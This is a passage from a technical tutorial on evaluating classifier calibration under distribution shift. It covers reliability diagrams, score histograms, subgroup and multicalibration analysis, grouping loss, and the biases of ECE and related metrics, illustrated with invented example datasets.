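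Smoothed accuracy curves have the same edge problem. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which covers classifiers of pulse signals, and *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) both use reflected Gaussian kernels in their calibration analyses. The second paper uses a bandwidth of 0.1. Without reflection, 42% of a kernel that wide centered at 0.98 would lie above 1.

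Lane also describes a beta kernel, whose bumps stay between 0 and 1. The bumps change shape with their position and are narrower near the edges, so the amount of smoothing varies along the axis.

Another remedy is to plot log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of probability. Confidences of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, so values near 1 spread out and the axis has no limits. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths confidences on this scale before converting them back. However, few readers can interpret log-odds at a glance, and the range from 0.5 to 0.9 shrinks to a short stretch of the axis. Probabilities of exactly 1 also become infinite, and these do occur because 32-bit storage rounds anything above about 0.99999997 to 1. An analyst has to cap such values and should state the cap, since it creates an artificial spike.

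Converting a log-odds density to a probability axis requires multiplying its height by 1/(p(1 − p)). That factor is 4 at a probability of 0.5 but about 1,000 at 0.999, so a small bump in the log-odds plot can become a tall peak on the probability axis.

A histogram with fixed edges at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on avoids all these problems, since no bar extends past 1. But one bar covers everything from 0.9 to 1, so the histogram would look the same if a classifier's confidences moved from 0.999 to 0.91. Splitting the last bin, for example at 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, reveals such a move. With unequal bins, the vertical axis should show either the number in each bin, labelled as a count, or that number divided by the bin's width. Fixed-edge histograms are the safest default for comparing source with shifted data, and adding a log-odds plot helps when most confidences are above 0.99.

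### Putting several datasets on one plot

Raw counts are the right choice when the number of cases matters, for example when a clinic needs to know how many scans its doctors will have to check. To compare the shapes of distributions from datasets of different sizes, the analyst should convert each to shares of its own total. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 examples in Source and 20 of the 100 in a shifted sample have confidence 0.95. The shares are 50% and 20%. Plotting software may instead divide by the combined total, as seaborn does by default, which would give 45% and 2%. Shares don't show the sample size, so the plot should state it. With 100 examples, a share of 20% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

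All the datasets also need the same bin edges and bandwidth, because a difference in smoothing can look like a difference in the data. Automatic settings usually adapt to each dataset. A common default makes the bandwidth proportional to the spread of the data and to n^(−1/5), where n is the sample size, so a sample 32 times smaller with the same spread gets twice the bandwidth. Its peaks look lower and broader even if the classifier's confidences have the same distribution. Choosing the settings on source data and keeping them fixed prevents this.

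Overlapping histograms are hard to read, even with semi-transparent bars. The textbook chapter *Visualizing distributions* shows that two overlapping histograms can look like three groups, because the overlap appears as a third colour. It recommends density plots for several distributions, but these can distort classifier scores near 0 and 1. For such scores, it is often better to draw only the outlines of the bars or to put separate histograms in a column with matching axes.

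### Counting the answers above a threshold

Ovadia and colleagues also plot the number of examples with confidence above each threshold, beside their threshold curves. For Source and Set B, the counts are 1,000, 960, 860, 700 and 500 at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. For Sets A and C, they are 1,000, 800, 600, 400 and 200. This plot is the cumulative plot turned upside down, with counts in place of shares. Dividing each count by the total number of examples gives the coverage.

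The number of wrong answers a user will accept at a threshold is the count multiplied by one minus the accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, this is 25 errors on Source, 10 on Set A and 100 on Set B.

A high count of confident answers is useful on source data if the answers are accurate. On images that belong to no known class, every accepted answer is an error, so the count at high thresholds should be as low as possible.

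### Separating right answers from wrong ones

When labels are available, drawing right and wrong answers separately shows where the errors are. The invented sets have these numbers of wrong answers:

| Confidence | Source | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 18 | 90 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.65 | 35 | 70 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 50 | 64 | 80 |
| 0.85 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
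| All wrong answers | 148 | 250 | 289 | 370 |
| Share at 0.95 | 17% | 4% | 35% | 11% |

Set A has more errors than Source, but only 4% of them are at the highest confidence, 0.95, so a user who distrusts the less confident answers will avoid most of them. On Set B, over a third of the errors are at 0.95, where users are least likely to check.

The share of errors at high confidence is a poor measure of calibration. It is larger on Source, where the classifier is calibrated, than on Set C, where it is overconfident at every level, because Source has more answers at 0.95. Even with 95% accuracy, 500 answers produce 25 errors. Comparing Source with Set B is fairer because their score distributions are identical, so the rise from 17% to 35% must come from the change in accuracy.

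Converting right and wrong answers to shares separately hides the error rate, because it gives Source's 852 right answers and 148 wrong ones equal areas. Stacked bars of counts avoid this. In each bar, the number of right answers divided by the total is the accuracy at that confidence, so one figure contains the information in both the accuracy curve and the score distribution. Chidambaram and Ge describe another way to combine the two, developed by Błasiok and Nakkiran, in which the accuracy curve is thicker where there are more examples.

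### Sharp predictions and correct ones

A classifier is sharp when it usually assigns most of the probability to one class, so that most of its confidences are near 1 and most entropies are near 0. A spread of confidences, as in Set A, means that the classifier rates some cases as much clearer than others. If all the confidences are close to one middling value, they are of little use for deciding which answers to check.

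A histogram of predicted probabilities doesn't show whether the predictions are right. An analyst can make a classifier more confident by dividing its raw scores by a positive number below 1 before the softmax. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67, and dividing them by 0.5 raises it to 0.87. This moves the histogram to the right, but accuracy doesn't change because the predicted classes stay the same.

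Chidambaram and Ge took an ImageNet classifier with 85.14% accuracy and replaced all its confidences with a single number, its accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. The ECE fell from 9.42 percentage points to 0.18, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 2.59. Accuracy was unchanged, so a paper reporting only accuracy and ECE would have ranked this trivial method first. Log loss more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, partly because the method spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. The problem is easy to see in a plot of the score distribution, which shows a single spike.

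## Choosing and comparing subsets

Both plots average over all the examples in them, so a classifier can look calibrated on a whole dataset while its confidence is too high on one part and too low on another. Redrawing the plots for separate subsets can reveal this, but the result depends on which subsets the analyst chooses and how many.

### Fixing the subsets in advance

A subset is useful if it matters to someone who relies on the classifier and the analyst can define it without looking at the results. Candidates can often be found in the dataset's metadata, such as the camera that took an image, the month, the hospital or the user's age group. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses a fixed collection of groups defined by such metadata. The analyst should list the subsets before drawing any plots, because a long enough search will find one with a bad curve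 by chance.

A classifier's overconfidence can vary a lot between user groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) divided survey respondents by ethnicity and education and subtracted accuracy from mean confidence in each group. The classifier was overconfident in every group, but the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.116 and was largest for Hispanic college graduates. In nine of the groups, mean confidence stayed between 0.560 and 0.582 while accuracy ranged from 0.482 to 0.548, so the differences in accuracy would have been almost impossible to detect from mean confidence alone.

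When researchers create the shift by corrupting images, they can make a subset for each grade of severity. *Beyond Accuracy* compared networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images with networks pre-trained on ordinary photographs. On clean images from two datasets, their average ECEs were 0.023 and 0.024 respectively. Under grade-3 cloud they were 0.44 and 0.25, so the results on clean images did not show which kind would be worse calibrated under cloud.

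Another option is to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For example, a classifier might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares seen and unseen subtypes by their differences in accuracy, mean confidence and ECE. In the invented example, the differences in accuracy and mean confidence are enough to distinguish Sets A and B, because mean confidence falls along with accuracy on Set A but not on Set B.

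The analyst can also choose subsets by predicted class, because the prediction is known before the analyst sees the label. A classifier may be calibrated overall and still be overconfident when it predicts "fox".

### Slicing by true class

Slicing by true class makes the diagonal unusable as a reference. In a two-class task, if the subset contains only examples whose true class is positive, every "positive" prediction is right and every "negative" prediction is wrong, whether the confidence is 0.55 or 0.95.

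Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 200 answers with confidence 0.75, of which 160 are "positive" and 40 are "negative". It gets 120 of the "positive" answers and 30 of the "negative" answers right, so its accuracy on each matches its confidence of 75%. Now group the same examples by their true class. The positive class contains the 120 correct "positive" answers and the 10 wrong "negative" ones, so accuracy on it is 120/130, or 92%. The negative class contains the other 70 examples, and accuracy on it is 30/70, or 43%. Grouped this way, the classifier looks underconfident on the positive class and badly overconfident on the negative class.

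Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, use weather forecasts for two cities to illustrate the underlying problem. An algorithm gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were as good as could be expected. But the mayor of A could complain that, on sunny days, the algorithm had given her city a much higher chance of rain than B. Nobody could have identified the sunny days beforehand, so it is unreasonable to expect accurate forecasts for them as a group.

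The same objection applies to any subset that depends on the outcome, such as the cases that later led to a complaint. Separate histograms for actual positives and negatives are still useful, since readers don't compare them with a diagonal.

### Opposite errors in one curve

Suppose a classifier gives 200 answers with confidence 0.75, half on daytime photographs and half on night photographs. It gets 90 of the 100 daytime answers right and 60 of the 100 night answers. Pooled accuracy is 150/200, or 75%, so the point lies on the diagonal. But the classifier is underconfident by 0.15 on the daytime photographs and overconfident by 0.15 on the night ones.

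If the mix then changes to 20% daytime and 80% night photographs, accuracy at this confidence falls to

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66.

The classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of photograph, and only the mix of inputs has changed. Covariate shift alone has therefore changed the accuracy-versus-confidence curve of a classifier that was calibrated on its source data.

Source itself could contain such a mixture. Its 120 correct answers out of 160 at confidence 0.75 might consist of 72 out of 80 on daytime photographs and 48 out of 80 on nighttime ones. If all the photographs were taken at night, accuracy at that confidence would be 0.60, the same as Set B's. Other kinds of shift could also produce that value.

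Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, tested a language model on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model was overconfident in some subjects and underconfident in others, and these errors cancelled in a pool of five subjects. The pooled curve was close to the diagonal and the ECE was 0.02, but each of the five subjects had a higher ECE on its own. Virology had the highest, at about 0.07, which is 250% higher than the pooled ECE.

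Li and colleagues also computed the ECE of LLaMA-65B, a 2023 model, in each of the 57 MMLU subjects. Most of these values were higher than the ECE for all the questions pooled. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because, with fixed bins, the pooled ECE can never exceed the weighted average of the subjects' ECEs, since gaps of opposite sign can cancel in the pool. ECE also tends to come out too high in small samples, and each subject has far fewer questions than the pool. The researchers acknowledge that small samples made some of their MMLU curves jagged, but report the same pattern on XNLI, where the samples were larger.

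More recent models also show opposite errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested twelve language models on four benchmarks without defining any subsets beforehand. For each example, they subtracted the model's stated probability from the outcome (1 or 0). They then trained a small network to place examples with similar differences close together, and averaged the differences over neighbouring examples. A negative average indicates a region where the model is overconfident.

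They first checked the method on artificial data with three clusters, where they knew the true errors. A stated probability of 0.75 corresponded to a true probability of about 0.52 in one cluster, 0.75 in another and 0.89 in the third. The probabilities looked nearly calibrated in the pooled diagram, but the method's estimates on held-out data correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. The language models' errors often varied with the input, though some models erred in much the same direction across a whole benchmark. The method can find regions that no metadata describe, but someone has to work out what the inputs in each region have in common.

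### When a change of mix is harmless

A change in the mix of inputs cannot bend the curve if two conditions hold. First, confidence has to equal the probability of being right for every input x,

P(correct | x) = confidence(x),

and not only on average over the inputs that share a confidence. Second, the source data must have covered the kinds of input that appear in the new data. All the inputs with confidence 0.75 then have the same 75% chance of a right answer, so it doesn't matter which of them become more common. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make a similar observation about predicted events: a predictor that gives everyone's true probability is calibrated on every collection of subsets.

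The second condition matters because source data provide no evidence about inputs they don't contain. A classifier might give the right probability for every kind of photograph taken by day or night and still be far too confident on X-rays.

Some shifts are harmless even when the first condition fails. If low-confidence examples become more common but the mixture of examples at each confidence stays the same, the score distribution changes without affecting the accuracy-versus-confidence curve. This may have happened between Source and Set A.

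### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimated how far real networks are from meeting the first condition. They give the example of a classifier that assigns each patient in a group a 0.6 probability of cancer. It is calibrated, because 60% of the group have cancer. But it could be that all the patients in one half of the group have cancer and only 20% of those in the other half do.

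Their measure comes from the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Applied to confidence, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score splits into

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

Calibration loss is the average squared gap between confidence and the accuracy at that confidence, so it measures the gap that the binned curve shows. Grouping loss is the average squared difference between the probability that the classifier is right on each input and its accuracy across all inputs with the same confidence. Irreducible loss comes from randomness and would remain even if the classifier gave the true probability for every input.

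In the mixture of day and night photographs, calibration loss is 0 because the pooled accuracy of 0.75 matches the classifier's confidence. If all the inputs within each group are alike, each input's probability differs from 0.75 by 0.15, so grouping loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. Irreducible loss is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.165. The total loss is 0.1875, but a reliability diagram shows only the calibration loss.

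Grouping loss is hard to measure because an input usually has only one label, which isn't enough to determine the probability of that label. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound instead. They sort the examples into 15 bins by confidence and split the data in half. On one half, they fit a decision tree that divides each bin into regions with different accuracies, using the features that the network computes just before its final layer. They then measure each region's accuracy on the other half. The spread of these accuracies within a bin gives a lower bound because it doesn't include variation inside a region.

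The estimate is corrected by subtracting estimates of two effects. First, measured accuracy differs between regions by chance, even when their true accuracies are equal. With 30 answers per region and a true accuracy of 0.75 everywhere, chance alone would add about 0.006 to the estimate, which is as much as the corrected estimate for some of the networks tested. Second, each bin combines answers with slightly different confidences, whose accuracies would differ anyway.

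Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet's own validation images they found little or no grouping loss. On ImageNet-R, which shows some of the same classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami, they found a substantial amount for most networks:

| Network on ImageNet-R | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, at least | The same after recalibration |
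|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Vision Transformer B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.019 | 0.021 |

Recalibration with isotonic regression cut the calibration loss of both networks to 0.000 but left their grouping loss almost unchanged, because answers that shared a confidence before recalibration still share one afterwards. ConvNeXt Tiny has the better reliability diagram before recalibration. After recalibration both diagrams look excellent, but ConvNeXt Tiny has larger differences in accuracy that the diagrams don't show. Its grouping loss of 0.039 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.2 between a region's accuracy and the accuracy of its bin.

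The researchers found the same contrast in BART, a language model they tested on sorting questions by topic. Its estimated grouping loss was 0.000 on topics it had trained on and 0.015 on new ones. Both results suggest that a classifier can be calibrated within groups on source data but not on shifted data. However, a low estimate does not rule out grouping loss, because the tree may not have separated the relevant groups.

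For most of the networks, estimated grouping loss was higher when all the images had simulated snow than when each had a random type of corruption. ConvNeXt Tiny's estimate was 0.021 with snow and 0.008 with the mixture. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that opposite errors from different corruptions cancel out. An analyst whose data has several types of corruption should therefore plot each type separately before pooling them.

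Separate corrections can help only if a shift affects some of the data differently from the rest. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, shows this for a simple model of networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as the members of a social network. In that model, a single temperature is the best correction if the shift is the same for every node.

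### Calibration in overlapping groups

Checking a few large groups one at a time can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose two cameras each supply 100 daytime and 100 night photographs, all with confidence 0.75. The classifier labels 90 photographs correctly from camera 1 by day and 90 from camera 2 by night, but only 60 from each of the other two combinations. Accuracy is then 75% for each camera and each time of day, so all four curves meet the diagonal at this confidence. Within every combination, however, accuracy differs from confidence by 0.15.

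Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which demands calibration in many overlapping groups at once. In terms of confidence, a classifier is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group S in the collection and every value p,

P(correct | confidence = p, input in S) = p,

up to a small tolerance. One photograph can belong to "camera 1", "night" and "camera 1 at night", and the equation has to hold in all three. It cannot hold for every conceivable group, because that would require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a limited sample. They therefore restrict the collection to groups that are large enough and that a simple rule can pick out from the inputs, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

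A multicalibrated classifier stays calibrated when the mix of the groups it covers changes. If "day" and "night" are in the collection, the classifier can't give 0.75 to both kinds of photograph in the first mixture, but it could give 0.9 to the daytime ones and 0.6 to the night ones. When night photographs become more common, more answers have confidence 0.6, but the curve stays on the diagonal. The change is visible in the score distribution, which doesn't require labels.

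Choosing the groups is hard. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) argue that this has limited the use of multicalibration in industry, because companies often don't know which groups need protection, or change their minds. Their method takes a list of features, such as age and country, instead of a list of groups. It trains decision trees to correct the predictions, using the features and the current predictions as inputs, and repeats this until the loss on held-out data stops falling. Meta developed the method and compared it in live tests with Platt scaling, which fits one correction to all the data. MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of 27 models. It also lowered ECE on 86% of more than 120 models at Meta. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how well the corrections work on data unlike those used to fit them.

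### A hundred intervals

Suppose an analyst draws curves for 20 subsets with 5 bins each and puts a 95% consistency bar on each of the 100 points. Even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated on every subset, about 5 points will fall outside their bars by chance. If the points are independent, the chance that all 100 fall inside their bars is below 1%. Overlapping subsets share examples, so their false alarms tend to occur together, which makes them look more convincing.

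Small subsets are the most likely to produce a large gap by chance. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* divides each subgroup's error by the subgroup's size, since otherwise a small subgroup could have a large error and barely affect the result. But searching for the worst of many small subgroups then tends to pick noisy ones. Tax and colleagues instead divide each group's error by its expected sampling noise and report the largest ratio. In their example, two errors are both 0.05, but one is 20 times the expected noise and the other only twice. At confidence 0.75, those ratios correspond to roughly 30,000 and 300 examples. A ratio of 2 is unremarkable, because the largest ratio averages about 1.6 even for a calibrated classifier with plenty of data.

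The most dependable remedy is a confirmation sample. The analyst searches for gaps in one half of the labelled data and tests only those gaps in the other half. If 7 of the 100 points look bad in the first half and all 7 are flukes, on average only 0.35 of them will look bad again. This works however freely the analyst searched, which is why Perez-Lebel and colleagues use one half of the data to form the regions and the other to measure accuracy. Each half has fewer examples, so its intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as the full data would give. Related examples, such as scans of one patient, have to go in the same half.

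An analyst can also widen the intervals instead of splitting the data. The simplest way, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of intervals, so each of 100 intervals becomes a 99.95% interval. The chance of any false alarm is then at most about 5%, even if the subsets overlap. For 100 answers at confidence 0.75, the interval widens from 0.085 to 0.15 on each side, so even the gaps in the day and night mixture would be borderline. The correction covers only the intervals that the analyst planned, and someone who tries 200 subsets but reports 20 has to correct for all 200.

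*Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) derives confidence intervals that hold for all groups at once, even groups chosen after seeing the intervals for others. Its formulas are for labels inferred from rough rules, so they don't apply directly to an ordinary reliability diagram.

Pooling small subsets reduces both noise and the number of comparisons. If ten clinics each have 10 answers at confidence 0.75, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.14 for each clinic but 0.04 for all ten combined. The analyst should merge clinics for a reason that was known before the results, such as a shared scanner model. If the merged clinics have opposite errors, these can cancel out and stay hidden, which is the problem that splitting the data was meant to solve. The analyst can instead keep a separate estimate for each clinic but pull it towards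 the overall average, most strongly for clinics with few answers.

An analyst can also use a single test to check whether the subsets differ before examining each one. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes two suitable tests. For a fixed list of groups, the analyst tests whether all the group means are equal. For groups that represent a larger population, such as 20 hospitals out of hundreds, the analyst tests whether the variance between groups is zero. To compare calibration, the analyst would average the outcome minus the confidence in each group. Neither test detects an error that all the groups share, so the pooled curve is still necessary. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, favours a test for miscalibration across all the subgroups in the data instead of a short list.

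Which remedy to use depends mainly on how the analyst found the subsets and how much data each one has. Corrected intervals suit a short list of subsets fixed in advance, with at least a few hundred answers at each point on the curve. With fewer answers, the analyst has to pool data first. After an open-ended search, the analyst needs fresh data to determine whether a gap is real, unless the intervals allow for every subset the search could have picked.

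## Summarising the gap in one number

An analyst comparing thirty models or a hundred subsets can't study every pair of plots, so each pair needs a summary number. The usual choice is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average distance between the binned curve and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the score distribution. ECE therefore combines information from both plots.

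### From the plots to ECE

Guo and colleagues sort n examples into bins and compute

ECE = sum over bins B of (examples in B / n) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|.

For each bin, the reliability diagram gives the gap and the histogram gives the weight. Sets B and C share a curve, with gaps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 from the lowest confidence to the highest. Their ECEs are

Set B: 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.16 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.141

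Set C: 0.20 × (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.120.

The classifier is less accurate on Set C than on Set B (0.630 against 0.711), and equally overconfident at each level of confidence. Set C still has the lower ECE, because the gaps are smaller at confidences 0.55 and 0.65, which account for 40% of the answers on Set C but only 14% on Set B. A lower ECE on new data may therefore reflect only a change in how often the classifier gives each level of confidence.

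The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. MCE ignores how many examples each bin holds, so it is 0.15 on both Set B and Set C. A bin with only three examples can also determine it if the classifier happens to get them wrong.

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, computed without bins. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. On Sets B and C it equals the ECE, at 0.141 and 0.120, because the classifier is overconfident at every confidence level. The ECE has no sign, so a classifier underconfident by the same amounts would get the same value. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the signed gap but not in the ECE, so a signed gap much smaller in magnitude than the ECE indicates that the curve crosses the diagonal.

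### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel in the ECE if they fall in the same bin. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers with confidence 0.6 and 100 with confidence 0.8, and gets 70 of each right. With a separate bin for each confidence value, the gaps are 0.10 in opposite directions and the ECE is 0.10. If both groups share one bin, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70 and the ECE is 0.

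Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error never exceeds the true error. They also show that for any choice of bins, the binned error can be 0 while the true error is at least 0.49. Their main measure is the square root of the average squared gap, but the result also holds for ECE.

The measured calibration error depends on the number of bins. When the image network VGG16 was recalibrated and tested on 25,000 ImageNet images, the error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. An analyst can't simply keep adding bins, however, because smaller bins are noisier, and this noise also raises the measured error.

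### Zero error without any information

The classifier's overall accuracy on Source is 0.852. If every Source answer had that confidence, the ECE would be 0, as it is with the real confidences. ECE therefore doesn't distinguish a useful score from a useless one, such as the forecast of a 30% chance of rain every morning.

The comparison in Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025), in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, includes a model that gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 0.1 for every image. Its accuracy is 10% and its ECE is 0.000. A ResNet with 93.6% accuracy has an ECE of 0.100. (Their ECE covers the whole list of probabilities, so these values aren't comparable with ECEs for confidence alone.)

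*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to ECE, describes a variant called MacroCE that doesn't reward constant confidence. MacroCE takes the average error for right answers and the average error for wrong answers, then averages the two. The error is one minus the confidence for a right answer and the confidence itself for a wrong one. On Source, MacroCE is 0.44 with the real confidences and 0.50 with the constant one. But it isn't 0 for a calibrated classifier, so it can't replace ECE as a test of calibration.

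### The noise floor

On a finite sample, even a perfectly calibrated classifier will have an ECE above 0. Its accuracy in each bin differs from its confidence by chance, and taking absolute values turns every chance difference into a positive one.

A normal approximation gives the size of the effect. If accuracy in a bin has standard error s, its average distance from the true value is √(2/π) × s, or about 0.80s. For 1,000 examples with Source's scores, the calculation is:

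| Confidence | Answers | Standard error | Average gap by chance | Gap × share of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40 | 0.079 | 0.063 | 0.0025 |
| 0.65 | 100 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.0038 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.0044 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.0040 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.0039 |

The last column adds up to 0.019. Source's own ECE is exactly 0 only because its figures are invented to lie on the diagonal. For any sample size n, the sum is

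0.80 × (sum over bins of √(share × p(1 − p))) / √n = 0.80 × 0.737 / √n = 0.59 / √n,

which is about 0.06 for 100 examples, 0.019 for 1,000 and 0.006 for 10,000. The first figure is rough, because with 100 examples the lowest bin has only four answers.

Labelled samples of shifted data are often much smaller than source test sets, so they tend to have higher ECEs even if calibration hasn't changed. Small samples inflate MCE even more. For a calibrated classifier tested on 1,000 examples, the bin at 0.55 alone has an average gap of 0.063.

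Noise adds much less to ECE when the true gaps are large, because chance then makes them smaller about as often as larger. With 1,000 examples, it raises Set B's expected ECE by only about 0.001. With 100 examples from each set, the expected ECEs are about 0.06 for Source and 0.16 for Set B, so the difference shrinks from 0.141 to about 0.10. In small samples, ECE can therefore differ between two datasets of unequal size even when the classifier is calibrated on both, and it can understate a real difference between datasets of equal size.

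Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias with simulated data. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers and drew samples from those curves, so they knew the true error. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate test with evenly spread scores, they needed more than 10,000 examples to reliably detect an error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

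An analyst can also use the simulation behind Bröcker and Smith's consistency bars to find what ECEs a calibrated classifier would get by chance on the analyst's own data, by computing the ECE of each simulated sample. For 1,000 examples with Source's scores, about 95% of the simulated ECEs would be below 0.03. An ECE of 0.025 on such a sample is therefore no evidence of miscalibration, whereas Set B's 0.141 is far outside the range.

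### Better bins and debiased estimates

The simplest improvement is to put the same number of examples in each bin. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, this reduced the bias of every binned measure they tested. Classifiers trained on CIFAR images make most predictions with confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put nearly all of them in the top bin and leave too few in the others.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose ECE-sweep, which chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. They tested whether using each measure to choose a recalibration method led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error. It did for seven of ten classifiers with ECE-sweep and for three with ordinary ECE.

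But ECE-sweep relies on accuracy rising with confidence, and the paper explicitly assumes no important shift between samples. If accuracy on shifted data drops at the highest confidences, the sweep may stop at two or three bins and hide the drop by averaging over it.

Debiased estimators keep the bins and subtract an estimate of the noise. This is simplest with squared gaps. For each bin of k answers, the debiased estimator that Kumar and colleagues adopt from meteorology replaces the squared gap with

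(acc(B) − conf(B))² − acc(B)(1 − acc(B)) / (k − 1).

The subtracted term estimates how much chance adds to the squared gap. Subtracting it lowers the weighted average of the squared gaps from 0.0204 to 0.0193 on Set B and from 0 to −0.0008 on Source. The estimate can be negative, although a squared error can't, because an estimator that is right on average has to come out below 0 for some samples when the true error is 0. Kumar and colleagues prove that with this correction, the number of examples needed for a good estimate grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in proportion to the number of bins.

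No such simple formula exists for ordinary ECE, because of the absolute values. Kumar and colleagues simulate new accuracies around the observed ones, average the ECE of the simulations, and subtract the excess of that average over the observed ECE as an estimate of the bias. They call this a heuristic, and it doesn't remove all the bias. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with an average ECE of 0.019, the simulations add as much noise again, so their average ECE is √2 × 0.019, or 0.026. The method then subtracts only 0.008 and leaves a bias of 0.011. In their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the corrected estimates were still much closer to the true ECE than the uncorrected ones, especially with many bins or few examples.

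The best correction depends on the true calibration error, which is unknown. Roelofs and colleagues found that the debiased estimator was less biased for perfectly calibrated classifiers, but ECE-sweep was less biased on average in simulations based on real classifiers. Both did better than ordinary ECE with equal-width bins.

### Smoothing instead of binning

A tiny change in confidence can also cause a large jump in ECE, and neither more data nor better bins fix this. *How Flawed Is ECE?* analyses the problem in detail. Suppose a classifier gives 200 answers with confidence 0.7, of which 140 are right. The ECE is 0. Now suppose the confidence is 0.701 for the right answers and 0.699 for the wrong ones, with a bin edge at 0.7. The upper bin has an accuracy of 1 and the lower bin an accuracy of 0, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.299 + 0.3 × 0.699 ≈ 0.42. Moving the edge to 0.65 puts all the answers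 back in one bin, and the ECE returns almost to 0.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a kernel, as a density plot replaces the bins of a histogram. Lane explains that their method smooths the residuals, which are the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus the confidence. Residuals of opposite sign cancel if their confidences are close relative to the kernel's bandwidth, and otherwise stay separate. The method then averages the absolute values of the smoothed residuals, giving more weight to confidences with more examples.

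The method automatically finds the bandwidth that equals the resulting smooth ECE, so small errors get fine smoothing and large errors get coarse smoothing. In the example with confidences of 0.6 and 0.8, the two are equal at about 0.08, which is between the ECE of 0.10 with two bins and 0 with one. In the example with 0.699 and 0.701, the smooth ECE stays close to 0 because the residuals almost cancel. On Sets B and C, all the errors go in one direction, so smoothing cancels none of them and the values remain 0.141 and 0.120.

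Smooth ECE still depends on the score distribution, and a classifier that always reports its accuracy as its confidence scores 0. Chidambaram and Ge found that the plots that accompany smooth ECE exposed their trivial constant-confidence method. They also found that the plots made it harder to compare two ordinary recalibration methods, because the plots don't show sharpness.

### The Brier score and its parts

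The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, distinguishes useful confidence from a constant value. Like log loss, it is a proper score, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

When each bin contains a single confidence value, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

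Reliability is the average squared gap between accuracy and confidence, so lower is better despite the name. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call it calibration loss. Resolution is the weighted average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, a. It is high when confidence separates answers that are usually right from answers that are often wrong. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), the Brier score obtained by giving every answer a confidence of a.

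| | Source | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.120 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.0204 | 0.0160 |
| Resolution | 0.0142 | 0.0200 | 0.0103 | 0.0116 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1261 | 0.1875 | 0.2055 | 0.2331 |
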